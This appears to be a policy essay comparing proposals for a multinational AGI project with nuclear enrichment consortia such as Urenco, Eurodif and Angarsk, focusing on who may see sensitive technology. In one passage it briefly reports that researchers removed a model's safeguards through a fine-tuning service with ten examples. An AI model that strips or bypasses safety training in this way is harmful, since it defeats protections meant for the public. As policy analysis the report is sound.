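| Plan | Could China join? | Members' say in decisions | Technical access for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes, but not as a founder | Votes, and a board seat above 1% of the investment | None listed beyond paid use of models |
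| Bridge-power partnership | Not designed for it | Collective control, with details left to the founders | Jointly developed secrets, with access varying by level of membership |
| US-led allied partnership | No | Mostly consultation | Use through an API, or weights held by licensed bodies |
| MAGIC | Yes | Not described | Findings the laboratory has vetted |
| Open Global Investment | Yes, as a shareholder | Shareholder votes | Not described |

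The two plans that offer members the most technology both exclude China. Five documents are too few to prove much, and they were written for different purposes. Still, nobody has yet published a plan that gives a rival state a board seat and specifies what that state may see.

### Showing members everything

Abecassis and colleagues come closest to letting every member see everything, though no plan goes that far. They do so for good reason. A country that cannot train or modify frontier systems depends on one that can. The supplier can cut off the service, hold back its best model, copy the data that users send, or build its own values into the system. A government that joined a partnership to escape these risks, but could not see how the partnership's model worked, would only have changed suppliers.

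They also expect companies in member countries to do their own later-stage training, which is hard without either the weights or good tools for adjusting the model. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a Science|Business article, makes a related argument using the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where working together spreads knowledge among participants. Full access would also let a sceptical director check the staff's claims.

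The comparison with CERN is limited because nobody can use CERN's discoveries to attack a power grid. Bostrom doubts that an AI project with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could prevent the theft of code or ideas before the models were made safe. This risk is a nearly decisive reason not to give a rival the full instructions for building the models. The reason is weaker among countries such as Canada, France and Japan, whose rivalry is mostly commercial, although Bostrom thinks that security could be daunting even in a coalition of allies.

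### Votes without technical access

The best argument for keeping even safety research from members is that some of it also makes models more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, better understood model. Someone could then apply that method to the largest existing models.

They think states would join anyway, for the economic benefits and for protection from a catastrophe. The laboratory would begin with narrow scientific systems, and it could share a result, such as a new cancer treatment, with one more country at almost no extra cost.

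Bostrom argues that when a rival government and its wealthy citizens own shares in the project, the government has something to lose if the project fails, and it has an alternative to sabotage. The rules of share ownership also already exist, so nobody has to wait years for a treaty.

Bostrom concedes that shares and votes are not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects. He thinks they might make those projects less urgent, or persuade rivals to give them up if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues offer historical precedents for their scheme, but in none of them did a capable state give up a technology and accept its benefits without the knowledge behind it. One precedent is the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which they say allowed developing countries to produce medicines that richer countries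 had developed. Producing a medicine requires knowing how to make it, so this precedent involved sharing knowledge as well as benefits.

### Only trusted allies

American agencies already share intelligence with the other Five Eyes countries and develop military technology with allies, so they have some idea how those governments vet people and guard documents. Belfield would build the project on these relationships. The project would have to start from almost nothing with China, and he considers the risk of espionage and theft unacceptably high.

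Belfield's project could still send adversaries redacted risk assessments and test results, to reassure them and discourage them from taking drastic action. A rival outside the project might therefore receive test results that MacAskill's treaty does not promise even to a Chinese governor of his project.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* also proposes choosing members by trust, but from a European point of view. Countries in the European Union and European Economic Area would at first share control with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later through further tiers of membership, while sensitive technology stayed protected.

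The plans differ on which countries to trust, depending on who drew up the list and what they hope to get from the countries left off. Britain and Canada are on every list, but the United States, which leads Belfield's project and MacAskill's, is missing from the European one. Belfield counts Taiwan among the allies, while MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to accommodate China.

A trusted government can still send an untrustworthy person. Klaus Fuchs, whom Belfield calls perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that no multilateral project could stop its technology from spreading, and thought this alone might be enough reason to drop the idea.

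An allies-only project avoids the problem of giving a rival a board seat, but its larger drawback is that the rival stays outside and keeps building its own AI. Belfield relies on chip controls to hold China back from the frontier, and he accepts that China could feel threatened.

### Releasing the weights to everyone

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a strong case for letting people download model weights and run them on their own machines, though he does not propose a joint project. He argues that restrictions push activity to places where nobody can supervise it. Employees use forbidden tools, smugglers move chips, and customers turn to suppliers outside Western rules. In 2025, American prosecutors broke up a smuggling network that had shipped at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

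Poorer countries lose the most from restriction. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud companies' data centres in only 39 countries, only 30 of which offer the kind of chip needed for AI. For many governments, a downloaded model may be the only advanced one they can run under their own control.

He adds that keeping the weights private does not fully protect a model's safeguards. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to strip the safeguards from an older OpenAI model whose weights were never public. This took ten training examples and cost less than 20 cents.

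Releasing a model's weights widely would end a joint board's argument over who may hold them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* notes that open weights alone do not settle who governs the data and computing that produced them, so other arguments would continue. A Chinese governor could download last month's model and still not know what the staff were training next.

Release is also irreversible. Once the weights are public, the developer's usage policy cannot control how people use the model (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), and users can remove the model's safety training in an afternoon.

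Gomes would move the controls into the chips. Hardware would keep signed records of large training runs, and the most capable models would run only on verified installations, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies. His version of openness for frontier models therefore looks more like Belfield's licensed weights than an ordinary download. He admits that older chips would keep working for years without such controls. He also accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks from models with extreme capabilities, which are the models a joint project would exist to build.

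Wide release would also weaken a rival's incentive to join, because a state that can download the project's best model for free has less reason to pay for a seat and even less reason to give up its own training runs in exchange for one.

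## How URENCO separates owners and operators from centrifuge designs

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, using centrifuges that could also produce material for bombs. Three European governments have jointly supervised the company for more than fifty years. Their treaties state in some detail who may see the technology, unlike the published plans for a joint AI project. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON share the remaining third, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026).

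The partners are allies, so Urenco cannot show how a rival would behave on a board. But when they agreed to pool their work in 1970, Britain had nuclear weapons, while West Germany and the Netherlands had signed a treaty promising not to acquire them. The shared technology could have helped either country break that promise.

### Why centrifuge designs are secret

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the percentage by spinning uranium gas in a tall, thin cylinder, so fast that the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall. The gas nearer the middle is then slightly richer in uranium-235, and pipes carry it to the next machine, which repeats the process. Each machine raises the percentage only a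 little, so a commercial plant links thousands of them. Textbooks explain this process, but the materials, bearings and balancing that let a cylinder spin that fast for years without breaking are secret.

The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and most of the work of making bomb material goes into reaching the enrichment level of reactor fuel. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 193 units if the leftover uranium contains 0.3% uranium-235. About 128 of those units, or two-thirds, go into reaching the 4% used in reactor fuel.

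A secret plant can also be small. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, and producing it takes about 5,400 separative work units. Urenco could supply 16.9 million of these units a year at the end of 2012 (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*). A plant with 0.03% of that capacity could make enough for one bomb a year.

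### Governments above the board

Urenco has an ordinary board, which sets the company's strategy and answers to the shareholders under British company law. A committee of governments has authority over the board on anything that might help to spread nuclear weapons. The Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed in March 1970, set up this Joint Committee with one representative from each government. Each representative has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous.

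Under Article II of the treaty (UK Government, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 1971), the committee decides "questions arising out of the classification arrangements and security procedures". It also rules on foreign licences, exports of equipment and enriched uranium, and any proposal for "the transfer outside the territories of the Contracting Parties of information" from the joint work. It approves the sites of major plants and any change in who owns the company. The company must carry out the committee's directives, but the committee has no role in daily operations, according to Urenco's *Governance* page.

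The treaty separates ownership from control of secrets most clearly in Germany, where RWE and E.ON own shares but only the government, which owns none, has a seat and a veto on the Joint Committee. The British and Dutch governments own shares and also sit on the committee, so their officials have to keep the two roles apart.

The unanimity rule protects the designs because nothing can leave the three countries unless all three governments agree. In a joint AI project with a rival member, the same rule would also let the rival block decisions the others thought urgent, such as warning a country outside the project about a dangerous fault. The rule worked at Urenco partly because the three governments agreed on what they were trying to prevent.

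In Article VI, the governments promise that nothing from the joint work will "assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and that the joint companies will not "produce weapons grade uranium for the manufacture of nuclear weapons". The first promise bars such help to West Germany and the Netherlands as well as to outside states without nuclear weapons, but not to Britain, which had tested a bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967.

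The treaty also bars members from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint company, and may go ahead alone only if the company does not accept within four months. These limits resemble the promise that members of a joint AI project would make to stop training frontier models, but they are much narrower because they cover only commercial work.

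Under the Almelo treaty, a member can leave after ten years by giving a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy and peaceful use still apply until the governments agree on a replacement. This is a sensible clause for any joint AI project to copy, since a state that leaves takes its knowledge with it, but it could be hard to enforce. A government can ask for arbitration if negotiations over a dispute fail, but any other government can block it by objecting on security grounds. A dispute about the misuse of secrets is the kind most likely to draw such an objection.

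### Moving the designs into a separate company

Urenco's centrifuge designs now belong to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and builds the machines. Urenco owns half of ETC, and the French nuclear company Orano owns the other half.

The arrangement began when Areva, Orano's predecessor, wanted to replace its enrichment plant. That plant used gaseous diffusion, which needs far more electricity than centrifuges do, and belonged to Eurodif, a consortium in which Iran held an indirect stake. Areva bought into ETC, to which Urenco had transferred more than thirty years of know-how, rather than spend years developing its own centrifuge.

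The three Almelo governments would not allow this until France had accepted rules like theirs. The four countries signed the Treaty of Cardiff in July 2005, and it took effect a year later. The treaty, published in the UK Government's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), sets up a Quadripartite Committee that works much like the Joint Committee. Each government has one vote, and all decisions must be unanimous. The committee decides on classification and on any transfer of centrifuge technology outside the four countries, and it can give ETC binding orders.

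The rule most relevant to a joint AI project is in Article VII, which requires the four governments to ensure that present and future shareholders of ETC do not gain access to classified information "by reason of such shareholding". The rule also applies to indirect shareholders, so it covers the companies and governments that own Urenco and Orano. Shareholders may still receive classified information for another reason, such as a safety task, but they cannot demand it as owners.

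Annex II sets the conditions for access to classified information. To see material graded confidential or above, a person needs a clearance from the relevant national agency and a "need to know". Anyone who is not a national of one of the four countries also needs the Quadripartite Committee's agreement. Before someone visits a restricted site in another member country, their own government must send written accreditation, and the notice of the visit must list the subjects they may discuss. The receiving country cannot lower a document's classification without the originating country's consent.

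France gave up any claim that ownership entitled it to see the designs, in return for a guaranteed supply of centrifuges. Article II protects the right of Urenco and Areva to buy as many centrifuges as they certify they need for their own enrichment work, and ETC may not discriminate between customers in the four countries. Centrifuges in a French plant stay in France and can run for many years, even if relations with the supplier deteriorate.

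A member of a joint AI project that used the finished model through an API would be less secure, because the host could cut off the service within hours. Equipment in the member's own territory, with the model weights sealed inside, would be closer to the French arrangement. The seal would have to be very good, because a thief who extracted the weights could copy them at once, without the manufacturing knowledge needed to copy a centrifuge.

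A second barrier protects competition. Urenco and Orano jointly own ETC but sell enrichment to the same customers, and the European Commission approved their joint ownership on the condition that they remain competitors. Hibbs and Rengifo explain that the shareholders may not give ETC's management commercial data, because it might reach the other owner. A joint AI project would need a similar barrier if its members also had companies selling AI services.

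### What an operator can and cannot see

Hibbs and Rengifo describe the enrichment plants as black boxes whose operators have no access to the technology inside the centrifuges. An operator can weigh the uranium that goes in, measure how enriched it is when it comes out, and count failed machines. That is enough to run a business and to tell whether ETC has delivered what it promised. International inspectors also visit centrifuge halls, under rules meant to protect the designs.

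The black box works well for centrifuges because the enriched uranium they produce reveals almost nothing about their design. AI models lack this protection because distillation, which trains another model to imitate them, needs only their answers.

Even at the enrichment plants, the separation is incomplete. Hibbs and Rengifo mention "gray" areas, in which ETC has shared limited classified information with regulators who must decide whether a plant is safe and with workers who build its centrifuges. In the United States, ETC shared this information with a small number of people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal nuclear safety regulator, and at Urenco's American subsidiary.

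The exceptions went to people whose jobs required access. The regulator owned no part of the company but could not license a plant without knowing how its centrifuges might fail. A joint AI project could likewise give a safety assessor access to details withheld from the directors who vote on the assessor's findings. The directors would then have to trust the assessor. This would be harder for a Chinese director relying on an American assessor than it was at Urenco, where the American government had appointed the regulator to protect the American public.

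### A separate treaty for the American plant

When Urenco began planning a plant in the United States, the country was already a nuclear superpower and had developed its own centrifuges. The three Almelo governments still refused to send it classified designs without a treaty. An interim agreement of April 1990, *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 1990), allowed Urenco to share only the information the project needed to obtain its licences and prepare for construction and operation.

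Under this agreement, classified papers went first to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by diplomatic bag or another secure government channel. The commission had to protect them at least as strictly as the Europeans did, limit access to authorised people, and obtain European consent before lowering their classification. If it lost a document or suspected a leak, it had to tell the Europeans without delay. The United States could use the information "for peaceful purposes only", a stricter limit than any the Almelo treaty imposed on Britain.

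The interim agreement lasted one year. The four governments signed a permanent one, the Treaty of Washington, in July 1992. Urenco says the treaty's purpose is to apply the Almelo conditions in the United States. The company's plant in New Mexico began operating in 2010. Another treaty, signed in Paris in 2011, prepared the way for a French-owned plant in the United States that would use the same centrifuges.

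The American case shows that a powerful state will sometimes accept foreign limits on what it may learn about a facility on its own soil. But the United States had little military need for the European designs, so it gave up little by accepting the limits. China would give up much more if it agreed to similar limits on frontier AI.

### The attempted sale of 2013

In 2013 all of Urenco's owners were prepared to sell. The British government wanted to reduce the national debt. RWE and E.ON had wanted to leave for over a decade, and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations had made them more determined to do so. In 2012 the Dutch government had preferred to keep its shares for security reasons, but in May 2013 it agreed to sell. Some estimates valued the company at about $15 billion. Press reports named possible buyers from Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

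The Dutch wanted the Almelo governments to have powers that would override the new owners' rights. Hibbs and Rengifo report that the governments would have approved each shareholder and the size of its stake, and could have taken away a shareholder's votes. The governments would also have had a veto over later share sales, a say in new enrichment contracts, and the right to dismiss directors who exposed the company to proliferation or safety risks.

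The last of these powers would help against a director who passed secrets to a foreign government, since the governments could dismiss the director without going to court. But dismissal cannot recover what the director has already learned, so the power would be most useful as a deterrent.

British and German representatives, and some of the interested buyers, told the Dutch that such conditions would make the sale unattractive. An investor who might lose its votes and could not choose its own directors would be buying little more than a share of the profits, and would presumably pay less. Governments bargaining over seats in a joint AI project would face the same problem, since every restriction on a seat makes it less valuable as compensation for stopping their own AI work.

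Hibbs and Rengifo thought the proliferation risk was low even without the Dutch conditions. New owners would have no seat on the Quadripartite Committee, which controls access to the designs, and weakening the treaties would require every government's consent. They saw a danger that owners from outside the three countries might press the Joint Committee to relax its oversight. But the German utilities, private shareholders for years, had never challenged the governments' authority over secrets.

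The sale did not go through. Hibbs and Rengifo had thought the governments might reach an agreement in November 2013, but the same owners still held the same thirds in 2026. The Dutch conditions may have been one reason. Enrichment prices also fell steeply in the years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when Japan closed its reactors, and this would have discouraged buyers whatever the terms. So the protection of the designs has never been tested with a shareholder from outside the treaty countries.

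### How A. Q. Khan obtained the designs

The Dutch were cautious about the sale because in the 1970s Urenco had suffered one of the most damaging thefts of nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he took a job in Amsterdam with FDO, an engineering firm that worked as a subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner.

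By most accounts, Khan had only a low-level security clearance, which did not allow him to visit the enrichment plant at Almelo, but he visited it within days of starting work, with his employer's consent. In late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner needed someone to translate German documents describing two advanced centrifuges, and Khan got the job because he knew German. He spent about sixteen days on the documents in one of the most sensitive parts of the site.

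India had tested a nuclear device in May of that year, and Khan had written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. A colleague at FDO, the photographer Frits Veerman, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors. In October 1975, after the Dutch authorities became suspicious, FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan in December with copies of designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts, and did not return to his job.

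A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because the authorities had not served the summons properly. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium with machines derived from the stolen designs. Khan's network later supplied the technology to other countries, and Hibbs and Rengifo trace secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran to the theft.

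Pakistan had no shares in Urenco and no seat on any of its committees. Even a perfect rule on what owners could see would not have stopped Khan, who got access through his work for a supplier. His clearance was supposed to limit his access, but the people around him treated it as a formality when they had a job to finish.

The joint project created part of the opportunity for theft, because engineers in different countries were sharing designs that somebody had to translate. A joint AI project would also need translators, as well as data-centre technicians and outside contractors, and some of them would handle more secrets than any director. A maintenance contractor could leak the training recipe even if the founders had spent years negotiating the rights of board members.

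The stolen designs also stayed useful for an unusually long time. Iran was still operating centrifuges descended from them in the 2020s, about half a century after Khan copied the originals. Better machines had long since made the design obsolete for commercial use, but a bomb still needed the same percentage of uranium-235. An old AI training recipe could likewise stay dangerous if it was good enough to produce a model that could, for example, help design a biological weapon.

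### What changed after the theft

According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the Almelo governments tightened security and, since at least the mid-1990s, have had a common system for protecting data, supported by their police and counterintelligence services. The Cardiff treaty's rules address much of what went wrong with Khan. A Pakistani national would now need the agreement of all four governments to see confidential designs. He would also need a reason to see the particular documents, and his employer's permission would not be enough. If one country's agency suspected a leak, it would have to inform the others promptly, investigate, and report what it had done to prevent another leak.

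Britain and Germany ratified the treaty quickly, but the Dutch parliament spent two years debating whether ETC would create new risks.

Nationality tests also have limits. In the late 1980s Iraq obtained centrifuge designs from German engineers, among them Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German company that made parts for Urenco's machines. A German court convicted him of treason in 1999. Schaab was a citizen of a member country and had worked with the technology in his job, so a rule against foreigners would not have stopped him. The need-to-know rule limits the damage such a person can do, but it cannot stop someone from selling what they need to know for their job.

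### Britain's request for military enrichment

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked for its help "to re-establish a nuclear fuel cycle for reactor fuel for defence purposes". In November 2024 the government had said it was exploring such a plan (UK Parliament, *Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, 2024). Britain's nuclear submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped producing highly enriched uranium for military use in 1962 and has since depended on the United States, which ended its own production in 1992.

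The request raises the question of whether the partners can stop a member from using the shared technology for military purposes, which the treaties hardly address. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, an analysis from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, finds few legal obstacles. The Almelo treaty bars Urenco from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but not for submarine fuel. The ban on using centrifuges outside the partnership covers only commercial activity. The promise not to help anyone acquire nuclear weapons is aimed at states that lack them, and Britain already has them.

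France joined 35 years after Britain, on stricter terms. The Cardiff treaty requires France to ensure that plants on its territory using ETC's technology do not make weapons-grade uranium for weapons. The treaty adds no restrictions on Britain, which is also a nuclear power.

The panel does not discuss a clause in Article IV of the Almelo treaty that may matter more. Under that clause, a government may use information it has received under the treaty only for the joint work, unless the partners agree otherwise. Making submarine fuel does not look like part of the joint work, so Britain would seem to need either an agreement with its partners or technology the clause does not cover.

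Such an agreement may already exist. On the day of the announcement, the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence. Berendsen (2026), in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, added that Urenco was obliged to cooperate and that its involvement was compatible with international law. The panel could not tell whether anyone had put the reservation in writing at the time.

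Britain had acted on a similar understanding before. In June 1982 the defence secretary, John Nott, told Parliament that Britain would build a plant at Capenhurst, where Urenco also enriches uranium, to supply the armed forces. Hansard (1982) records that the plant would be "entirely separate" from the civil facilities and would enrich uranium only to an intermediate level, leaving the final stage to the United States.

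The panel thinks a separate plant is again the most practical choice. Britain could in principle produce submarine fuel at Urenco's existing plant in Capenhurst, but the partners would probably not approve, because they created the company for commercial enrichment. A dedicated military plant would avoid Urenco's ownership structure and the treaty's requirement for inspections. The panel expects that its centrifuges would still come from ETC, which supplies Urenco's plants.

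Neither the Joint Committee nor the Quadripartite Committee has an explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member or attach conditions to their supply. But the guarantee of supply covers only the enrichment businesses of Urenco and Areva, so the International Panel on Fissile Materials concludes that a British military plant could not rely on it. The Dutch, German or French governments could try to block a sale by instructing their representatives in ETC to vote against it. They might have to depend on this company vote even though they wrote two treaties to control the technology. If the Dutch minister is right that Urenco must cooperate, the vote might breach an unpublished obligation.

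A refusal looks unlikely, and the panel expects the project to go ahead. The Dutch cabinet said that Britain's ambition contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. Germany had made no public statement when the panel wrote. France has little reason to object, since its own enrichment plant supplies fuel for naval reactors.

The founders of a joint AI project would have to settle the same question before any member joined. A ban on outside commercial use would leave each member free to use the shared methods in its armed forces, and an unpublished exception for one founder would give a later member good reason to distrust the rest of the agreement. The Dutch government has said it cannot publish further details of the British request. If the partners approve the supply of centrifuges through ETC, they may be able to treat the decision as an internal company matter, and the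 panel is unsure how much of it the public could examine.

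## Shareholders without technology at Eurodif and Angarsk

Unlike Urenco, its French-led competitor Eurodif had a hostile shareholder from 1979. Iran had acquired its stake under the Shah, and the Islamic Republic kept the shares after the revolution. Russia later set up a similar company at Angarsk in Siberia, with Ukraine among its shareholders. In both companies, foreign states held equity while the host country kept the enrichment technology. They are therefore close precedents for giving a rival member a board seat without access to secrets.

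### How Iran came to own a tenth of Eurodif

France founded Eurodif in 1973 with several European partners, who wanted enriched uranium without relying only on American and Soviet suppliers. Its plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more easily, so the gas on the far side is slightly richer in it. The main secret was how to make the barriers.

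Belgium and Italy offered sites that were at least as good as the French one on economic and technical grounds. Genton's report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1980), explains that the plant went to Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, only because the French Atomic Energy Commission used all its influence as owner of the process. According to Genton, the benefits of a French site included better protection of the barrier secret and freedom from the political risk of depending on a plant abroad, a risk that every other shareholder had to accept.

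Iran joined Eurodif after the Europeans. In February 1975 it agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment, according to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a ruling by the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court. Iran's atomic energy organisation took 40% of a new company, Sofidif, and the French state company Cogema took the other 60%. Sofidif held 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect share was 10%.

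This share originally came with a right to 10% of the enriched uranium. At full capacity the plant could supply 10.8 million separative work units a year, which Genton estimated was enough for about a hundred 900-megawatt reactors. Iran's 10% could have fuelled about ten. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. It also took 20% of Coredif, a company that was considering a second plant, according to a 1977 American report made public in Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

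Iran had much less influence over Eurodif than a 10% stake suggests, because it held that stake through Sofidif, which was mostly owned by the French company Cogema. Unless a private agreement protected Iran, France could decide how Sofidif used its votes. Together with Cogema's direct 36.5% stake, those votes would have given France more than 61% of the votes in Eurodif, and Iran would have had none of its own.

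### The break and the settlement of 1991

In June 1979 Iran's new government told Eurodif that it was giving up its nuclear programme and would buy no enriched uranium. It had already stopped making payments it owed as a shareholder and customer. This account comes from a French court, which is not a neutral source, but Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* also reports that Iran cancelled first, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. An analysis from the Stimson Center, an American research institute, says that the Europeans reneged on the deal after the revolution, but it omits Iran's cancellation.

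Eurodif went to arbitration and put its losses at more than 9 billion francs over ten years. It also asked a Paris court to freeze the money that France owed Iran on the loan, and the court agreed. Sofidif joined the request, although Iran owned 40% of Sofidif. The repayments on the loan that had helped Iran get into the project therefore became security for claims against Iran. The two sides fought over the freeze in the French courts for a decade.

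The dispute also became part of a wider quarrel between the French and Iranian governments. When they reached a partial agreement in 1986, French officials hoped that Iran would help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* (1986). France repaid $330 million under the agreement, as MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* reports.

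A final settlement came at the end of 1991. According to Arms Control Today, Iran recovered a total of $1.6 billion, including interest. American prices were by then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so the money bought less than the original loan would have in 1975.

By then Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran remained a shareholder but never received any fuel from Eurodif.

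The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) later explained that, under the 1991 agreements, Iran had no access to technology and no right to enriched uranium. It added that Sofidif took part in the work of Eurodif's supervisory board, collected its share of the dividends and passed them on to its own shareholders. Iran had therefore given up the right to uranium that made the stake attractive in 1975, but kept its investment and an indirect place on the board.

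Sanctions then stopped the income. In December 2006 the United Nations Security Council ordered states to freeze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation, among others. France required ministerial approval for payments to the organisation and refused to approve the Sofidif dividend. Iran kept its shares, so it still owned part of a working enrichment plant but could get neither fuel nor money from it. The plant closed in 2012.

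### How well Eurodif kept its secret

Iran remained a shareholder for more than thirty years after the revolution, and there is no public evidence that it learned how to make the barriers. When it built its own enrichment plants, it used centrifuges descended from designs A. Q. Khan had copied in the Netherlands. Eurodif's arrangement seems to have protected the technology even when relations with one of its owners were at their worst.

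The plant stood on French soil under French law, and the foreign partners had no part in operating it, so France did not have to rely on them to keep its secrets. The French government still allowed for the possibility that they would learn something. An agreement that France, Belgium and Spain signed in March 1980 restricted what a state without nuclear weapons could do with any technology it had learned through the project. Iran had not joined this agreement when Genton wrote his report.

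But Iran may never have tried very hard to get the secret. A diffusion plant is enormous, and Eurodif's plant used about as much electricity at full output as three large reactors produce. Centrifuges were a far better choice for a country that wanted to enrich uranium cheaply or secretly. A rival member of a joint AI project would have a much stronger motive to steal, because it could run stolen model weights on a few servers.

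The secrecy also made it harder for the partners to govern. Arms Control Today points out that they lacked critical information and might have struggled to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in new technology. Eurodif's owners eventually faced such a decision when they had to choose a replacement for diffusion. A partner could compare electricity bills and prices without knowing how a barrier worked, but it would have had to trust French engineers about how much longer the old equipment could last or how much they could improve it.

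Eurodif's partners mainly needed to know whether the plant would make money and deliver fuel, and they could check both from outside. The directors of an AI project would also have to judge whether a new model was dangerous, which they could not do from sales figures and delivery records.

### Russia's version at Angarsk

Russia's project began as an offer to Iran. Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk* reports that in November 2005 the Russian foreign minister proposed that the two countries jointly own an enrichment company on Russian soil. Days before a meeting to discuss the plan, Iran announced that it would restart its own enrichment work. President Putin then extended the offer to other countries, and Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre in 2007.

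Russia described the terms in a statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007) records a promise that members who kept their non-proliferation commitments would receive their guaranteed services "whatever the turn of events". Members would also be entitled to dividends, but Russia would not give them enrichment technology or state secrets.

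Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia each took 10% of the Angarsk centre, leaving Russia with 70%. Armenia paid 2.6 million roubles, or about $77,500, for its shares (World Nuclear News, *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre*, 2012). Ukraine had paid the same number of roubles in 2010 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center*, 2010).

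The shares were cheap because the company owned no centrifuges. It buys enrichment from Russian plants and passes it on to members. PIR Center's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (2022) shows that the planners described this as an initial arrangement, to last until Russia had converted the Angarsk plant into a joint-stock company. But according to the World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, updated in 2026, the company still arranges access to Russian plants and does not operate one.

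This leaves the shareholders with little to decide. Loukianova describes a management board of the shareholder states, with the IAEA as an observer, and the founding agreement also provides for a joint advisory committee. The board can deal with contracts, uranium stocks and dividends, but the centrifuges belong to other Russian companies, and Russia holds a large majority of the shares. Kazakhstan has more say over new members, which need agreements with both Russia and Kazakhstan. Russia approved Ukraine's membership in February 2009, but Kazakhstan did not approve it until January 2010.

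It is unclear how much the members gave up in return. Loukianova reports that the centre's charter requires them to forgo enrichment at home, but the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* says the project was meant to provide access without restricting national fuel programmes. Kazakhstan did commit to forgoing enrichment, despite early doubts that a country with so much uranium would agree. But it was also getting joint mining and enrichment ventures with Russia, so its 10% of the centre was only part of what it received in exchange.

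Few other countries wanted to join. Russia approached Uzbekistan, Japan, South Korea, South Africa and several European countries, and was prepared to sell up to 49% of the shares. By 2012 it had sold 30%, all to former Soviet republics with close nuclear ties to Russia.

### Ukraine's shares after the invasion

Ukraine's stake never supplied much of its fuel. The contract covered 60,000 separative work units a year, about 3% of the roughly 2 million the country needed (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Power in Ukraine*, 2026). Ukraine bought most of the rest from Russia under ordinary contracts. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine began to buy more from Westinghouse, an American company with a fuel factory in Sweden.

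Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 ended what remained of the partnership. In June Westinghouse agreed to supply all of Ukraine's nuclear fuel, and in August Ukraine withdrew from its nuclear power agreement with Russia, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine terminates cooperation with Russia in nuclear power sector* (2022) reports. In February 2023 Ukraine imposed sanctions on the Angarsk centre for fifty years, according to BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*, although a Ukrainian state company still owned a tenth of it.

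The shares may still exist. Neither government appears to have announced a sale or cancellation, and the centre's website still lists Ukraine as a member. Ukraine might have to change its own sanctions rules before it could sell its stake. *Додаток до рішення Ради національної безпеки і оборони України* (2023), the official annex to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's sanctions decision, bans all dealings in securities issued by Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, and the same measure may apply to the centre.

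Ukraine ended the cooperation, so Russia did not break its supply promise the way France did with Iran. But Russia's promise of fuel is worth little to Ukraine while the Russian army occupies its largest nuclear power station.

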